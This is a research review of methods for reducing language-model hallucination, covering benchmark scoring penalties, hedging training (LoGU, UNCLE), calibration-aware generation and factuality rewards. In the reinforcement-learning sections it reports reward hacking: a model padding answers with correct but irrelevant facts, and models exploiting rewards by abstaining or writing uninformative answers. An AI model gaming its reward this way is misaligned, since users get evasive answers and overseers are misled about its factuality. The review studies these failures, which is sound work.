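*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces false statements to two stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only from text that states them. If the training text never gives a person's birthday, a model that has learned how biographies are usually written may still supply a date, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

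The share of facts that appear only once in the training text gives an estimate of how common these errors will be. Suppose the text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. This 20% share estimates the chance that the next birthday to come up is missing from the text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if its training text contains no errors.

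The proof assumes that questions follow the same distribution as the training text and that the model's probabilities match how often things occur in that text. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors but fails to imitate the training text. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that hallucination is not inevitable once later training changes the model.

The usual tests discourage training a model to say "I don't know". If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting doubt and one gave partial credit.

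### When guessing pays

They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. "I don't know" always scores zero.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Score if 95% sure | Score if 60% sure | Score if 30% sure |
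|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 1 point (t = 50%) | 0.90 | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| 3 points (t = 75%) | 0.80 | −0.60 | −1.80 |
| 9 points (t = 90%) | 0.50 | −3.00 | −6.00 |

The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3. Guessing always raises the expected score when there is no penalty, but with a penalty of 3 points, only giving the first answer does.

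Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to adopt such penalties, because a few separate hallucination tests would not outweigh all the tests that reward guessing. Their argument shows which behaviour the grading favours, but not how much hallucination it causes.

### State, hedge or omit

In a long answer, the model makes this decision for every claim. Suppose it is 95% sure that Ilse Brandvik was a botanist, 60% sure that her field guide appeared in 1952 and 30% sure that she taught in Bergen. With a threshold of 75%, it should state only the first claim. It can write that the date is uncertain, write "in the 1950s" or leave the date out, but if it refused to write the biography, it would also omit that she was a botanist.

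Grading the whole answer as right or wrong favors caution even more, because each added claim lowers the chance of a flawless answer. If that chance is 36%, adding the date lowers it to about 22%. If the model is rewarded only for flawless answers, adding a claim can therefore never raise its expected reward, however useful the claim is.

### LoGU: teaching a model to hedge

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LoGU*, trained two small models to express doubt about particular details. Their method has four steps:

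1. The model writes an answer, and GPT-4o checks its atomic facts by the FActScore procedure.
2. GPT-4o turns some of the false claims into statements such as "I am not sure when she was born", drops the other false claims and reassembles the text.
3. The model trains on the revised answers.
4. In a second round, the model learns to prefer the revised answer to the original, and the original to a version that hedges true claims and states false ones.

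The table shows the average answer from Mistral-7B before and after both rounds. The questions in WildHallu are about people and things that came up in real chatbot conversations.

| Prompts | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Hedged claims after training | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 17.7 → 12.3 | 27.9 → 6.5 | 6.3 | 401 → 256 |
| LongFact | 28.4 → 21.8 | 4.6 → 2.1 | 5.4 | 283 → 278 |
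| WildHallu | 20.8 → 18.9 | 8.3 → 3.5 | 4.5 | 212 → 267 |

On biographies, the training raised precision from 38.8% to 65.4%, and the model lost one correct claim for every four wrong ones it stopped making. On LongFact, where 86% of its claims were already right, it lost nearly three correct claims for every wrong one it stopped making. Yang and colleagues conclude that the training preserves the content of the answers, but the LongFact figures contradict this. The token count doesn't reveal the loss because hedges also add tokens.

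The model was asked about each hedged detail separately, to check whether its hedges were justified. On biographies, 81% of the hedges were about a specific detail that the model then got wrong. On LongFact, 55% were, and the rest were either too vague to identify a specific detail or covered facts the model could have stated.

Human raters found LoGU's answers most helpful when training aimed to hedge 20% of claims. At 60%, both helpfulness and fluency fell.

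### UNCLE: testing whether models admit doubt

Open-ended prompts make it hard to compare how well models hedge, because one model may express doubt about a birthday that another never mentions. *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses about 4,000 prompts that list the details to cover, such as a film's director, running time and awards. Each detail has a short question and a reference answer.

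The researchers asked each model every short question five times and counted a detail as known if at least one reply was right. They then asked for a long answer and told the model to express uncertainty where it was unsure. All ten models hedged fewer than 10% of the details they did not know. In long answers, GPT-4 had the highest rate, at 6%, and Llama-3-8B's was 1.1%. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may do better.

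Training on long answers with hedges raised the share of unknown details that Llama-3-8B hedged to 40.7%, but the share of known details that it stated correctly fell from 81.6% to 57.6%. The reported averages imply that about 62 of every 100 details were known, so training added about 15 justified hedges per 100 details and removed about 15 correct statements. UNCLE's overall score counts the two equally, so it barely changed, from 50.7% to 51.1%. Training on a mixture of long and short examples raised it slightly more, to 53.6%.

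The test may exaggerate this drawback, because a detail counts as known in UNCLE if just one of five replies gets it right. A detail that the model gets right only 20% of the time therefore has a 67% chance of counting as known, even though the model should hedge it under any of the penalties in the scoring table.

### Keeping only the reliable steps

Calibration-aware generation, the method in *Only Say What You Know*, lets a reasoning model explore doubtful ideas but keeps them out of its answer. The researchers build the training examples as follows:

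1. The model reasons about a question and answers it.
2. VeriScore checks the claims in each reasoning step. The step counts as reliable if the share of supported claims reaches a threshold, and thresholds of 0.4 to 0.5 worked best.
3. GPT-5 rewrites the answer so that its facts come only from reliable steps, without adding anything new.

The model then learns to write the reasoning, a reliability label for each step and the revised answer. After training, it assigns the labels itself, without search or the repeated sampling that semantic entropy needs. Smaller models go through a second stage, in which a larger trained model guides their token choices.

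Across five sets of prompts, the first stage raised Qwen3-14B's VeriScore F1 from 67.5 to 73.1. Training on revised answers without the labels reached 69.7, and training with the labels but the original answers reached 68.0, so most of the gain depends on combining the revised answers with the labels. Changing "unreliable" labels to "reliable" also made the model's answers longer, and the opposite change shortened them.

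Training Qwen3-8B to refuse to answer when unsure lowered its F1 from 65.6 to 30.2, whereas training it with both stages of calibration-aware generation raised F1 to 70.6.

Retrieval can still help much more than this training, because it can supply the right date when the model would otherwise leave out a doubtful one. On biographies, calibration-aware training raised Qwen3-8B's F1 from 39.9 to 49.6, while retrieval alone raised it to 84.4 and the two together raised it to 88.2. On FAVA, a set of broader factual questions, training helped slightly more than retrieval, raising the score from 71.2 to 75.1, compared with 73.2 for retrieval.

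### Rewarding factual answers

Reinforcement learning can reward a model directly for factual answers, but rewarding precision alone encourages it to say little. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that a model can also exploit the reward by giving correct facts that don't address the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, their model called him an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

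Their team, mostly at Meta, therefore combined three terms. For an answer with F supported claims out of T,

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × w,

where w is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to the original model's and 0 otherwise. With λ at 0.1, an answer with 10 supported claims out of 10 earns 1.15 from the first two terms, and one with 40 out of 50 earns 1.16. Precision and detail then roughly balance, and the third term is meant to catch irrelevant answers.

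*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler score, the binary retrieval-augmented reward. A verifier model compares the whole answer with web passages about the question. The answer gets 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. A claim that the passages don't mention can therefore pass.

On short questions, "I don't know" also earns 1, so a model could maximise the reward by abstaining every time. A second term, the KL penalty, prevents this by penalising the model for moving away from its original probabilities. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the trained Qwen3-8B abstained 55% of the time, and its wrong answers fell from 71% to 27%. When it had to answer every question, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so it had not forgotten the facts. This gives experimental support to Kalai and colleagues'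 argument, since a reward that accepts "I don't know" reduced guessing.

The next table compares training methods for Qwen3-8B. The error rate is the average share of incorrect claims on biographies and WildHallu. AlpacaEval uses a judge model to rate answers to general requests.

| Training | Error rate | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| Fine-tuning on the most factual of eight answers | 60.9% | 55.7 |
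| Preference training on more and less factual answers | 53.4% | 53.0 |
| Reward from a judge of overall quality | 65.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 53.9 |

The VeriScore reward cut errors nearly as much as the binary reward, but the answers became vaguer and less useful. This may be partly because the VeriScore reward appears to lack the Meta team's terms for detail and relevance. With the binary reward, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers when the KL penalty was too small. The researchers stopped training if the model's score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%, which helped protect the AlpacaEval score.

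### More selective, or only shorter?

The table below compares answers before and after training, using each team's own tests.

| Method | Precision | Correct detail | Length | Judged quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoGU, Mistral-7B, biographies | 39% → 65% | 17.7 → 12.3 claims | 401 → 256 tokens | People rated the version with 20% hedging most helpful |
| Calibration-aware generation, Qwen3-8B, five sets | 60% → 70% | Recall 79% → 77% | 63% shorter | Better in most comparisons |
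| Meta team's reward, six sets | Up 23 points | 23% more claims | – | Preferred over half the time |
| Binary reward, Qwen3-8B, biographies | 24% → 54% | 8.8 → 8.6 claims | 30.0 → 13.6 claims | AlpacaEval 54.7 → 53.9 |

Deleting claims at random would leave precision unchanged, so it gives a baseline for how many correct claims a shorter answer should keep. The binary-reward model cut its biographies from 30.0 claims to 13.6 and kept 8.6 correct ones, while random deletion would have left about 4.0. LoGU's biographies kept 12.3 correct claims, against an expected 7.3. On LongFact, though, LoGU kept 21.8 where random deletion would have left 20.6, so its training hardly favored correct claims there.

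A baseline that is harder to beat is cutting off the end of the answer, since openings tend to be more accurate. This cannot plausibly explain the binary reward's result, because keeping 8.6 of 8.8 correct claims that way would require the last 16.4 claims of the original biographies to include only 0.2 correct ones. But these averages don't show whether the model picks out correct claims within each biography or writes very little about people it barely knows. Counting correct claims separately for famous and obscure people would help distinguish the two.

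Calibration-aware generation is harder to assess, because VeriScore's recall has a ceiling. If 20 supported claims are enough for full recall, an answer that drops from 50 supported claims to 25 still gets full recall, despite losing half its correct detail. Readers who want a thorough answer may therefore lose more than the method's small drop in recall suggests.

On these figures, the Meta team's reward and the binary reward preserve correct detail best. LoGU is worth using mainly when the original model makes many errors.

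### Whether the gains hold up

*Only Say What You Know* reports a rerun of the binary reward in which it had much less effect. On biographies, Qwen3-8B's precision fell from 30.7% to 29.6%, whereas Chen, Asai and colleagues had reported a rise of 30 points. In Llama-3.1-8B, across all five sets, the reward raised recall from 67.7% to 81.0% and left precision about the same. The two teams scored claims differently, and the rerun served as a baseline for a competing method, so neither result settles how well the reward works.

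*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) independently tested five other training methods, including the Meta team's, and could not fully reproduce any of the published results. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and used the same tests throughout. Only two results, both on long answers, were significantly better than the original model's.

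Their run of the Meta team's method used only a tenth of the published training steps, so its results are weak evidence against the full method. Precision on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, while the number of correct claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. The trained model also included true but irrelevant claims, like the facts about immigration law, in 36% of its biographies. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for every method that wrote long answers.

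A better measure of coverage would count only facts that belong in the answer. *Beyond Precision* (2026) builds a list of relevant facts from documents retrieved for the question and measures how many of those facts the answer includes. Similar lists can serve as rewards. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards a model for being truthful and for covering facts that the original model could already state correctly. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) scores each answer against a rubric of the information the question calls for.
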